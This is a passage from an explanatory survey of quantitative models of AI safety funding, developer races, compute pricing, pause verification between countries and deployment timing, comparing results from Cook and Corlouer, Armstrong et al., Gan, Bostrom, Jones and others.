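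The same curve can reverse the advice for early AGI arrival. In one case with a median arrival date of 2030, the chance of success starts at 0.1 percent, research can largely replace influence, and the discount rate is only 0.5 percent. The model then recommends saving now, which amounts to a bet that AGI will arrive late.

The amount of money matters more than its timing. Halving the starting capital lowers the objective by 31 percent, and multiplying it by ten roughly doubles it. The best spending schedule is generally 5 to 15 percent better than the simple rule of spending only each year's investment returns.

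### One rate for many possible futures

In an appendix added in November 2022, Cook replaced most of the fixed inputs with probability distributions and used a Monte Carlo search to find spending schedules that do well on average over many random draws. In this version, capital can shrink as well as grow. The best constant spending rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best choice was about 8 percent before then and 6 percent after. Cook used few draws and called the results preliminary.

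These rates are far below 35 percent, and the lowest equals the constant 4 percent rate that did poorly in the main results. Allowing for uncertainty therefore removed most of the case for a dramatic increase in spending, although the best rate was still higher than the rate at which funders were spending, which was at most 3 percent.

Cook and Corlouer cite a second model in support of faster spending. In that model, a funder uses a growing stock of money, skills and trust for work that soon loses its value, and should draw down 5 to 10 percent of it a year if the median arrival is 2030, but no more than about 3 percent if it is 2040 or 2050. The model doesn't count work that builds up skills or knowledge as spending, so its rates aren't comparable with those in the table and give the 5 percent minimum only weak support.

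### Why a simpler model can recommend waiting

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens 2021) had studied the same problem a year earlier, using six inputs. In its model, a group of donors decides once a decade how much of its capital to spend on safety research. Everyone dies unless total research reaches an unknown required amount before AGI arrives. If humanity survives, the donors get value equal to the logarithm of their remaining money.

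Dickens also found that donors should spend faster if arrival is earlier, but his rates are much lower. If the median arrival date is ten years away, they should spend 5 percent a year in the first decade. With a median of about 2050, spending peaks at 3 percent. If the median is 100 years away, they should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1 percent a year. Cook and Corlouer recommend 25 to 35 percent for a median eight years away and 5 to 15 percent for 2050, so different arrival dates can't explain the gap.

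Two assumptions explain much of it. The first is how quickly money can become research. In Dickens's model, donors can convert any sum into research at once and at the same price, so they lose nothing by saving up for one large purchase. Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3 makes large purchases very inefficient. Suppose a funder has $100 million and can earn 20 percent by waiting a year:

| Plan | Research if the price is constant | Research with an exponent of 0.3 |
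|---|---|---|
| Spend $100 million now | 100 | 3.98 |
| Spend $120 million next year | 120 | 4.20 |
| Spend $50 million now and $60 million next year | 110 | 6.65 |

With a constant price, waiting is best unless AGI is likely to arrive within the year. With the exponent, splitting the money produces 58 percent more research than waiting, even if AGI is certain not to arrive. The exponent also makes some research spending worthwhile no matter how distant AGI is, as in the square-root version of Jones's model.

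The other assumption concerns how much leftover money is worth. Dickens's donors accept a somewhat higher risk of extinction so that they will be richer if they survive. In an earlier draft he gave leftover money no value, and the best plan in the model was then to spend a much larger share each decade, and sometimes everything at once. He changed this because fast spending seemed a trivial result if donors could buy nothing else, and because he had no firm view of the world after AGI. Cook has since written that capital probably won't be useful after AGI, which supports giving leftover money no value.

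### An error in the unit of money

The economist Philip Trammell, who has his own models of when philanthropists should spend, commented on Cook and Corlouer's work after reading it quickly. He thought the approach largely right for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget, but found mistakes he considered large enough to make the numerical conclusions unreliable. For example, it seemed to him that the value of spending after the fire alarm relative to before it depended on the unit of money.

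The equations show how this happens. Cook and Corlouer expected late research spending to be less productive, so they lowered its exponent from 0.3 to 0.05. But a smaller exponent makes the result smaller only for numbers above 1. For numbers below 1, it makes the result larger. Spending of $100 million a year is 100 if the unit is a million dollars and 0.1 if it is a billion:

| Unit of money | Research per year before the alarm (exponent 0.3) | Research per year after the alarm (exponent 0.05) |
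|---|---|---|
| Millions of dollars | 3.98 | 1.26 |
| Billions of dollars | 0.50 | 0.89 |

Early spending is about three times as productive as late spending when money is measured in millions, but late spending is almost twice as productive when money is measured in billions. This dependence on the unit is an error rather than an uncertainty, because no fact about the world could show that millions are the right unit. Checking the units exposes the error, which varying the other inputs would have missed.

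Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after an alarm, so the error can't affect them. He added that with amounts in millions and capital in the thousands, a lower exponent does reduce returns as intended. The size of the reduction still depends on the unit, however. Cook proposed using the same exponent in both periods and multiplying late returns by a constant k, so that research grows by x^η before the alarm and k·x^η after it. He later called the original implementation "subtly problematic" and said he hadn't computed the results with a corrected approach.

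The error affects the tests of the alarm. In those tests, a six-month warning that lets the funder spend 10 percent of its money raises the objective by 36 percent, and a one-year warning that lets it spend 20 percent raises the objective by 56 percent. The Monte Carlo search also allows late spending, but it uses the same returns before and after the alarm, so it avoids this mismatch. It remains unclear whether expecting a warning should make a funder spend more or less beforehand. In the original tests, the recommended early spending is higher with a warning, but in the Monte Carlo appendix Cook expected that removing the alarm would raise spending.

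### A funder that controls only part of the money

Trammell also criticises the assumption of a single funder. Someone who controls only part of the total has to consider what other funders will do and how they will respond, which makes the problem a game rather than an optimisation by one decision-maker. Games quickly become too hard to solve as a modeller adds detail. Trammell's own work uses a simple game, and he thinks this partly explains why his conclusions differ.

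With an exponent of 0.3, the value of an extra dollar depends on how much other funders spend. If they spend ten times as much next year as this year, an extra dollar next year buys only a fifth as much research as one spent now. A small funder should then give this year unless it can multiply its money by five by then. But if every small funder does this, spending this year rises and the advantage of giving early shrinks.

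Cook called the criticism fair. He had started the project for funders trying to prevent AI from causing suffering on a vast scale, a field with essentially one large donor. He still thought that modeling a single funder was a good enough approximation for AI safety, because donors share the goal of avoiding catastrophe and their work probably doesn't change developers' behavior much. Trammell didn't know whether the approximation was close enough. Donors with the same goal can still disagree about when advanced AI will arrive, and developers' reactions raise further strategic problems.

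### Changes since 2022

The 2022 rates are now out of date. The $4 billion in starting capital came from an estimated $32.3 billion of wealth among donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources. More than half, $17 billion, belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after Cook and Corlouer published their advice. Without his fortune, the movement's wealth would have grown by about 6 percent a year from its 2015 level of $10 billion, rather than the 20 percent the model initially assumes. In a test with 5 percent growth, the recommended rate fell but stayed above actual spending.

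Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have also moved earlier. In October 2022 the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was 2040. Cook soon listed the shift to earlier dates on Metaculus among the updates his model needed. A funder who expects AGI around 2030 now has about four years left, half as long as in the table's first column.

Potential funding has since grown far beyond the 2022 estimates. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Anthropic's shares began trading in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, a stake worth $112 billion at the offering price. If AI safety received 15 percent of that, the fraction Cook and Corlouer assumed for donors in 2022, it would get about $17 billion, four times the model's starting capital. But many employees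 can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring, and Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that the value of the donations depends on the share price.

In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), William MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that donors should spend most of their money once AI is rapidly improving itself. They expect investments to grow 10 to 100 times, and AI workers to remove the hiring bottleneck that limits charities today. They consider the case much weaker for small donors. According to an August reply, *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026), MacAskill's draft suggests that a large donor might give 5 percent of its current budget before the end of 2029. The reply recommends 30 to 50 percent. Spread evenly over that period, MacAskill's figure is about 1.5 percent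 a year and the reply's is 9 to 15 percent.

In the reply's example, a donor's $1 billion could be half of this year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, other donors' AI shares will have grown too, and the $10 billion will be part of about $1 trillion a year. With Cook and Corlouer's exponent, it would then buy only about a tenth as much extra research as $1 billion does now. Under Cook's proposed correction, waiting is better only if k is above about 10, meaning that the same spending produces more than about ten times as much research during the intelligence explosion as it does today. Cheap AI researchers could make k that large. But MacAskill himself worries that charities may need years of practical experience to use large sums well, and that no amount of AI labor can shorten that time.

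## From one decision-maker to competing developers

The regulator in Gan's model, the society in Jones's and the funder in Cook and Corlouer's each decide alone. Trammell's objection that funders respond to one another applies even more to AI companies, which compete for customers and a technological lead. Researchers who model competing developers usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer can gain by changing only its own choice. A policy that is best for a single planner can fail when developers compete, because each developer reacts to the policy and to its rivals.

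*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small race model to show how large the gap can be. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

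Suppose there are two teams, μ is 0.4, enmity (e) is 1 and nobody knows any team's capability. A planner would tell both teams to choose full safety, since each would still win half the time and there would be no risk of disaster. But if one team complies, the other can cut its safety from 1 to 0.6 and be sure of winning, because the capability gap can't exceed 0.4. Its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The team that complied now has a reason to cut its own safety too. In equilibrium, both teams choose a safety level of μ/(en), where n is the number of teams. Here that level is 0.2, so the probability of disaster is 80 percent and each team's expected payoff falls to 0.1.

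### Information about rivals

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Whether it is worse for them to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the other parameters. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | μ = 0.4 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
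| Nothing | 60% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 82% | 19% |
| Everyone's capability | 73% | 23% |

The safer policy changes at a μ of about 1.67. If a regulator can't keep teams ignorant of their own capability, it should make them disclose it to each other below that value and let them keep it secret above it. When μ is high and teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks, so a dangerous winner is likely only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, which happens more often than every team being weak. At an enmity of 1, disclosure is never the safer policy.

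Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied the same question with a less extreme contest. In their 2022 draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they trace the danger of disclosure to the older model's assumptions that the slightest lead wins the race outright and that only the winner can cause a disaster. They relax the first assumption by adding a decisiveness parameter, which sets how much a lead improves the odds of winning. Disclosure then makes rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners if they learn that they are close. At moderate decisiveness, the drop in competition is often the larger effect, so public information is safer than private information.

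The case of two teams that know they are evenly matched shows why decisiveness matters. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, these teams take no precautions. If each unit of lead instead adds m to the logarithm of a team's odds of winning, the equilibrium safety level is 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1, where e is enmity. When enmity is 1, the safety level is 0.2 if m is 10, and the teams take full precautions if m is 2 or less.

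The second assumption affects the level of risk. In the draft, the race is more dangerous if losers can also cause a disaster, because losers tend to be weaker teams that cut more corners and because each team relies on the others' precautions.

None of these teams can watch a rival and respond over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies keep adjusting their speed while a safety threshold rises at a fixed rate. A disaster becomes more likely as the leading company's capability rises further above the threshold. In this model, pacing is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, which favors transparency. The case for disclosure therefore depends on how decisive a lead is and whether rivals can respond to what they learn.

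### The price of compute

Governments can make compute cheaper with subsidies or dearer with taxes. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask how its price affects safety when each developer buys compute and splits it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s). A developer's performance p and safety s are

p = B · X_p^β

s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ)

A and B measure productivity, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with compute. The parameter θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and its chance of causing no disaster is s/(1 + s). The winner gets a prize worth 1 if nobody causes a disaster. If somebody does, every developer loses d.

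Combining the two equations makes safety proportional to X_s^α · X_p^(−θβ). A developer that doubles both uses of compute multiplies its safety by 2^(α − θβ), so safety improves only if θ < α/β. Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold for prices. If developers are identical, cheaper compute lowers the risk of disaster when θ < α/β and raises it when θ > α/β. (Their introduction reverses this condition, but their equations and formal claim both give it as stated here.) They tested the claim by solving the game for many parameter values but did not prove it.

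Safety spending is a poor guide to the effect. Suppose two developers have α and β of 0.5, a disaster costs as much as the prize is worth, and each developer starts with a 90 percent chance of causing no disaster. Solving the model's equations for a halving of the compute price gives:

| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used for safety | up 84% | up 103% |
| Money spent on safety | down 8% | up 1% |
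| Chance that nobody causes a disaster | 81% to 82.8% | 81% to 80.7% |

Developers use much more safety compute in both columns, but their spending on safety and the risk both fall in the first column and both rise in the second. A government that judged the subsidy by safety budgets would therefore reach the wrong conclusion in both cases.

The effect of subsidizing one developer can also reverse as the subsidy grows. A small subsidy may make the race closer and more dangerous, but a large enough one leaves the rivals unable to compete, so the favored developer can choose nearly perfect safety. This last result assumes that developers value performance only as a way of winning.

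The choice of which developer to subsidize is just as sensitive to the model's assumptions. If only the winner can cause a disaster, a modest subsidy does more good when it goes to the more productive developer, provided θ is above −1. If every developer can cause one, the less productive developer is the better recipient when θ is low. Helping the more cautious developer can backfire because its rival may cut corners to keep up. In a summary of the work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen doubts that price changes alone are a promising policy and expects discounts for companies that pass a safety audit to work much better.

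Jensen and colleagues also describe work by Han and co-authors (2021) on taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development. Both reduce risk under some conditions, but only taxes can lead to overregulation and suppress too much innovation.

### The number of companies

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), the sign of a resource policy's effect depends on market size instead of θ. Companies divide scarce resources between safety and speed, and speed improves their chance of reaching AGI first. If more companies share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and AGI becomes more likely to end in catastrophe.

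When there are more than a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A company that quits would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by another, so it may as well try to win. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk changes sign at the same critical number. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the researchers work, extra resources can improve safety when there are few companies, because each can invest in both speed and safety. In that case, limits on compute could make the race more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

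The advice to have fewer competitors doesn't always hold either. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with private information and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19 to 44 percent if μ is 2. If μ is 4, the same change lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because the winner is less likely to be weak when more teams compete.

Models also differ on whether fear of catastrophe slows a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), everyone bears the cost of a catastrophe, so the cost cancels out when a developer compares moving first with waiting. Fudenberg and Koh instead find that a high enough disaster risk rules out perpetual racing. In their model, the leading company's capability determines the danger, so a leader that slows down makes itself safer too.

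### Three racing companies

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies going through the same takeoff period as the single company in Gan's compute allocation model. Each company chooses a constant share of its compute for research, keeps safety at 5 percent and uses the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, each company keeps a basic value and may also win a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of winning the prize against a rival by 2.5.

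A company accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough cumulative hazard. Gan calls the required amount a hurdle:

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate of 0.0025, κ is the sensitivity of the contest to arrival dates (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value (0.5). Discounting is multiplied by N because each company counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. This term is 0.0075, and the contest adds 0.075, for a total of about 0.083. If one rule sets the research share for all three companies, nobody gains a head start and the companies jointly count all the hazard, so the hurdle is only r. The coordinated companies therefore slow down far more:

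| | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, speed earns no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four companies race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

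The first row is partly an input, because Gan chose κ so that racing companies would put 50 percent of their compute into research. The model therefore isn't independent evidence that commercial rivalry explains their speed. The estimated importance of the prize for speed also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If companies first count all the hazard they cause, removing the prize closes only the last 39 percent. The average of the two orders is 65 percent, but it falls to 44 percent if full speed carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent.

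The common rule removes competition but still recommends far less research than Gan's single-company model, so the difference between 0.06 percent and the single-company model's 50 percent research share should not be attributed to competition. The common rule maximizes the companies' discounted value, while the single-company regulator minimizes hazard. Also unlike the single-company model, the common rule keeps the safety share fixed and has no deadline or service budget.

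The deadline alone raises the best research share from 0.06 to 7.7 percent. The service budget also matters. If customers can use all the compute that research frees after takeoff, the single-company model's equations imply that they would lose about 65 index units under the 7.7 percent rule. That loss is roughly 18 times the model's baseline service budget.

Companies compete harder when the race is shorter. With the prize and κ held fixed, they put 95 percent of their compute into research if a full-speed takeoff lasts 9 months, but only 33 percent if it lasts 36 months. The benefit of a common rule changes much less. The rule lowers the risk from 77 to 9.8 percent in the short race and from 66 to 3.8 percent in the long one.

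A promise by one company achieves little. If one company cuts its research to 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent, a reduction about a quarter as large as under a common rule. A small cut can even make rivals speed up. They slow down only if the ratio of the prize to each company's basic value exceeds N(N − 2), where N is the number of companies. This threshold is 3 for three companies and 8 for four. Gan's baseline ratio is exactly 3, so rivals don't react to a small cut. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, find that a credible commitment by one company should make its competitors slow down.

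Complete openness would slow the companies in Gan's model even without a rule limiting their speed. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would take into account all the hazard its research added. The best average research share would again be 0.06 percent. In practice, companies would publish late and keep some results private, and foreign rivals could use what they published.

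### A rival country

The common rule looks much worse if another country keeps racing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a follower that starts six months behind the leading country. The follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely, as in the AI Futures Project's estimate for China. In the calibrated model, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's ideas, which help less as the gap closes. If the leader cuts research to 0.06 percent of compute, the follower overtakes it after 13.6 months. To stay ahead until it finishes, the leader must put at least 0.85 percent of compute into research.

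Which policy is best depends on whether the danger ends for both countries when one of them finishes, for example because the winner can protect everyone. Gan calculates the global probability of catastrophe with and without this assumption:

| Leader's policy | Danger ends when one country finishes | Danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
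| 5% research, 25% safety | 41% | 86% |
| 0.85% research, 25% safety | 67% | 67% |
| 2.5% research, 5% safety | 57% | 83% |
| 0.85% research, 5% safety | 72% | 72% |

The pause is the best of these policies in the first column and almost the worst in the second, where a research share of 0.85 percent does best. With a share that low, the follower catches up just as the leader finishes. The leader's slower progress prolongs the danger if one country's success would have ended it, but otherwise gives the leader more time to learn about safety.

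Adding a rival can also cause a rule meant to reduce risk to increase it. Gan tests a monthly risk cap, which lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 percent, and an age limit on research models, which lowers it to 68 percent. But when the follower is racing, and if the danger ends when one country finishes, the cap raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent and the age limit raises it to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader late in takeoff, so the follower can catch up while its own AI is at its most dangerous.

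### Verifying a pause

A pause by both countries avoids this exposure. After a 24-month mutual pause with safety research, the global risk is 7 percent if the danger ends when one country finishes and 79 percent if it doesn't. But each government must believe it could respond in time if the other advanced in secret.

In Gan's model, at each review date, each government gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A government that advances secretly gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond, and a government that waits while the other advances gets 0.6. Without monitoring, racing is better for each government whatever the other does, so each ends up with 1.0 instead of 2.5.

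Monitoring uncovers a secret advance at an average rate of m per month. If the other country learns of it within w months, it restarts its own program, and the cheater gets 1.0. A government has no reason to cheat if

3.2 · e^(−mw) + 1.0 · (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This requires m to be at least 0.383/w. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from a mutual pause, so m can't exceed about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.9 months.

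Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret program started later would catch up faster. The follower's catch-up time, which Gan uses as w, falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. The agreement is therefore sustainable only until month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to at least month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules it out from the start. Even when an agreement is possible, a race is also an equilibrium.

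These dates depend heavily on the stakes, which Gan chose as an illustration. The payoffs assume a 10 percent risk if both countries pause and 40 percent if both race, while the takeoff model gives 2.3 percent for a 36-month mutual pause and 80 percent for a race. With the takeoff model's figures, the leader would at first rather wait than restart a dangerous race, so its threat to respond to cheating isn't credible, and the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If full speed carries a 25 percent risk instead, cooperation is worth less and the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. The level of risk can therefore determine whether a pause is possible, although it had no effect on Gan's funding threshold.

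The game also assumes that the follower wins something decisive by overtaking a paused leader. If all that mattered was finishing takeoff first, the follower would gain nothing decisive by cheating in Gan's baseline, because the leader would restart on schedule and still finish first.

### Safety budgets and displaced effort

Many arguments about safety spending assume that a company will give up a fixed amount for safety and use it where it removes the most risk. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* identifies conditions under which this assumption is reasonable. In one, the company shares safety advocates' concerns but can't slow down much because a competitor is close behind. In another, its staff can win concessions up to some total cost and choose the most useful ones.

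Even then, the budget needn't be fixed. A company with a larger lead gains less from moving even faster and may spend more on safety. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, better-resourced companies can likewise spend more on safety when the market is small.

The assumption fails when a company acts to satisfy regulators, the public or outside assessors whose beliefs about safety differ. The company then adopts the measures that satisfy them at the lowest cost, whether or not those measures remove much risk. A model that ranks measures by hazard removed per unit of cost wouldn't predict this behavior. A larger safety budget could pay for work that looks good in an audit but does little to reduce risk.

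Outside funding can also replace a company's own safety spending. Suppose a company would spend $100 million on a kind of safety work because its customers demand it. If a charity pays for $30 million of the same work, the company can cut its own spending to $70 million and leave the total unchanged. The charity adds to the total only if it pays more than $100 million or funds work that the company wouldn't have done. With a fixed safety budget, by contrast, the company would spend the $30 million it saved on other safety work.

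Companies can also offset outside help by moving faster. In Gan's race, making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the risk from 75 to 63 percent if companies kept their research shares unchanged. But they raise those shares from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. For the larger improvements Gan tests, the faster race cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain.

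A rule that raises every company's safety share to 25 percent has a similar effect. Under Gan's equations, it would lower the risk to 46 percent if the companies kept their research share unchanged, but they race faster and the risk is 54 percent. They also leave customers with no compute, which real companies probably wouldn't do. Gan's companies ignore revenue from customers during takeoff, so these figures may overstate how much companies would speed up.

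An offset of this size can change a close ranking. In the invented example of sources A and B, A no longer ranks above B if companies offset more than a sixth of A's effect and none of B's. A funder comparing safety projects therefore needs to estimate how companies would respond to each one. Companies have strong commercial reasons to make their products reliable, but much weaker ones to develop ways of checking that a foreign rival has paused, so outside money for verification probably displaces less of their own work than outside money for reliability.

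## Rules for pausing, deployment and risk ceilings

Slowing AI development gives safety researchers more time to learn, but it also prolongs exposure to the AI models that already exist. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan derives a condition that weighs the two effects. A short pause lowers total risk if

m · A > w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in a month of pausing, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard while capability stands still. At the start of Gan's baseline takeoff, a month of pausing removes about 0.119 of cumulative hazard and adds 0.002. Later, the current model is more dangerous and less hazard is left to reduce. From month 15.9 of the 18-month takeoff, a pause adds more hazard than it removes. If the company moves its research compute to safety during the pause, it gains safety knowledge about twice as fast, and this switch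 comes at month 16.7. If it gives all its compute to customers, the switch comes at month 14.8.

### Slowing down when researchers learn nothing

The condition assumes that after the pause, the company follows the same path it would have followed without one. Other ways of slowing down have different effects, which are easiest to see when safety research produces no knowledge.

If safety research is useless, a company that permanently cuts the share of its compute going to capability research only adds to its state risk. Gan tests compute floors that leave 7.7 percent of compute for capability research and stretch takeoff to 30 months. With useless safety research, these floors raise the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 80 percent. An age limit of 21 months on the models used for research raises it to 92 percent, because the limit slows the company most near the end of takeoff, when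 state risk is highest.

A 12-month pause at the start nevertheless lowers the probability to 70 percent. The company's compute keeps growing while it waits, so it later passes through the dangerous levels faster. Waiting adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, but the faster passage reduces it by 0.201. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk.

This benefit depends on step risk being proportional to speed. If rapid progress makes each gain in capability more dangerous, the accumulated compute could make an early pause harmful. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that unused compute could produce a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed.

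### When to deploy, and for whom

Older models treat deployment as a single decision. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises a minimal version that Binder published in 2021. Humanity faces a background risk of extinction, b, every year until it deploys a superintelligent system, and deployment itself carries a one-off risk, r, that falls as safety improves. Humanity should wait as long as the chance of a successful deployment, 1 − r, grows proportionally faster than b. If r falls at a constant rate k, the best time to deploy is when

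r = b/(b + k)

With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year and a deployment risk that falls by 10 percent a year, humanity should wait until the deployment risk is just under 1 percent.

Bostrom instead counts the expected life-years of people alive now. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that success would cut their mortality to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options were to launch now or never, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

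When people can wait for safety to improve, Bostrom counts ordinary death as the background hazard, and it is about 25 times as likely each year as the extinction risk in the example above. The table applies both objectives to a deployment risk that starts at 50 percent, using Bostrom's mortality figures without discounting.

| Yearly fall in deployment risk | Best delay for humanity's survival | Best delay for the life expectancy of people alive now |
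|---|---|---|
| 1% | 170 years | none |
| 10% | 38 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 8.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 3.1 years | 1.7 years |

If safety improves by 1 percent a year, someone who cares only about humanity's survival should wait for generations, while someone who cares only about people alive now should launch at once, even if they agree on every technical fact. The last column also shows that moderate rates of progress justify the longest waits, as Bostrom points out, because waiting achieves too little when progress is slow and a short wait is enough when it is fast.

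Several of Bostrom's extensions change the best delay. Discounting future life-years favours waiting if AI only makes life longer, but favours haste if it also makes life much better. Risk aversion lengthens the best delay. Medical progress that doesn't depend on superintelligence would also lengthen it, because people could wait with less danger of dying first.

For many parameter settings, Bostrom recommends reaching the necessary capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

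### Learning from time or from use

Waiting can also reveal how dangerous a technology is. Economists disagree about whether this favours slow adoption, and Gan describes two of their models. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find that adoption should be gradual when society learns about a technology's risks over time, while Joshua Gans (2025) finds that learning from adoption itself generally favours faster adoption.

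An invented example shows how the source of information can reverse the advice. Suppose a technology has a 10 percent chance of being harmful. Full use in the first year gains 1 if it is safe and loses 20 if it is harmful, for an expected value of −1.1. All later years of safe use are worth 10 in total.

If society will learn by the end of the year whether the technology is safe, even without using it, it should wait and adopt the technology only if it is safe. This plan has an expected value of 9. But if society can learn only from use, it learns nothing by waiting. Suppose that using the technology at a tenth of full scale for a year is enough to reveal whether it is safe. That trial has an expected loss of 0.11 and makes the later gain of 9 possible, so society should start at once on a small scale.

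The argument for a trial is much weaker if even small-scale use could cause the whole loss. With a loss of 100, the trial's expected loss would be 10, more than the 9 society could gain from it. The value of early use as a way to learn about advanced AI therefore depends on whether limited deployments also limit the damage.

### Whether to develop AI at all

Before he turned to safety budgets, Jones (2024) modelled an AI that raises consumption by a fraction g each year but carries a yearly extinction risk δ. Society decides how long to run it. As Houlden (2024) explains in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a summary and extension of Jones's paper, society should run the AI until a year of life is worth g/δ times annual consumption.

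An extra year of life is worth about six times annual consumption in the United States today. The multiple rises as people get richer, because additional consumption matters less to them. How fast it rises depends on risk aversion. For 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, Jones's rule gives:

| Risk aversion | Years to run the AI | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total extinction risk |
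|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is less than 6, so society should never turn the AI on, whatever its risk aversion.

The contrast is sharper if AI could make consumption infinite. Under logarithmic utility, infinite consumption has infinite value and justifies any risk short of certain extinction. With risk aversion of 2, utility can never rise above 7 on a scale where life today is worth 6, so society should accept a risk of at most 14 percent. With risk aversion of 3, the limit is about 8 percent. (These limits assume that consumption stays constant without AI.)

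AI that lowers mortality changes this result, because longer life doesn't lose value the way extra consumption does. Suppose AI doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and people discount their own future by 1 percent a year. The longer life alone would justify a 25 percent extinction risk. Combined with infinite consumption, it raises the limits to 36 percent for risk aversion of 2 and 31 percent for risk aversion of 3.

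Houlden assumes the economy grows 2 percent a year even without AI, which Jones's simple version leaves out. With risk aversion just above 1, this shortens the best length of time to run AI from 37 years to 15. Houlden also tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause helps only when risk aversion is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9 percent. Otherwise the delay in growth outweighs the added safety.

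Houlden at first found few cases that justified a pause of any length. In August 2025 he reported that the code had stopped at local optima, and that a corrected version found worthwhile pauses the original had missed.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that society should in some cases prefer not to develop transformative AI. This conclusion is sensitive to risk aversion, as are their estimates of willingness to pay for safety. Under their logarithmic utility function (risk aversion of 1), with 30 percent growth after an AI takeover, 2 percent growth without AI and 3 percent discounting, society should accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 45 percent. With risk aversion of 1.5, the acceptable risk is at most about 0.5 percent, however fast the economy would grow.

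### Slowing early or late

The AI Futures Project cares most about slowing down late in takeoff. It argues that extra time is worth more then, because haste is most dangerous and more capable AI models can help with alignment and governance. It objects to fixed compute shares partly because they add most of the extra time at low capability levels.

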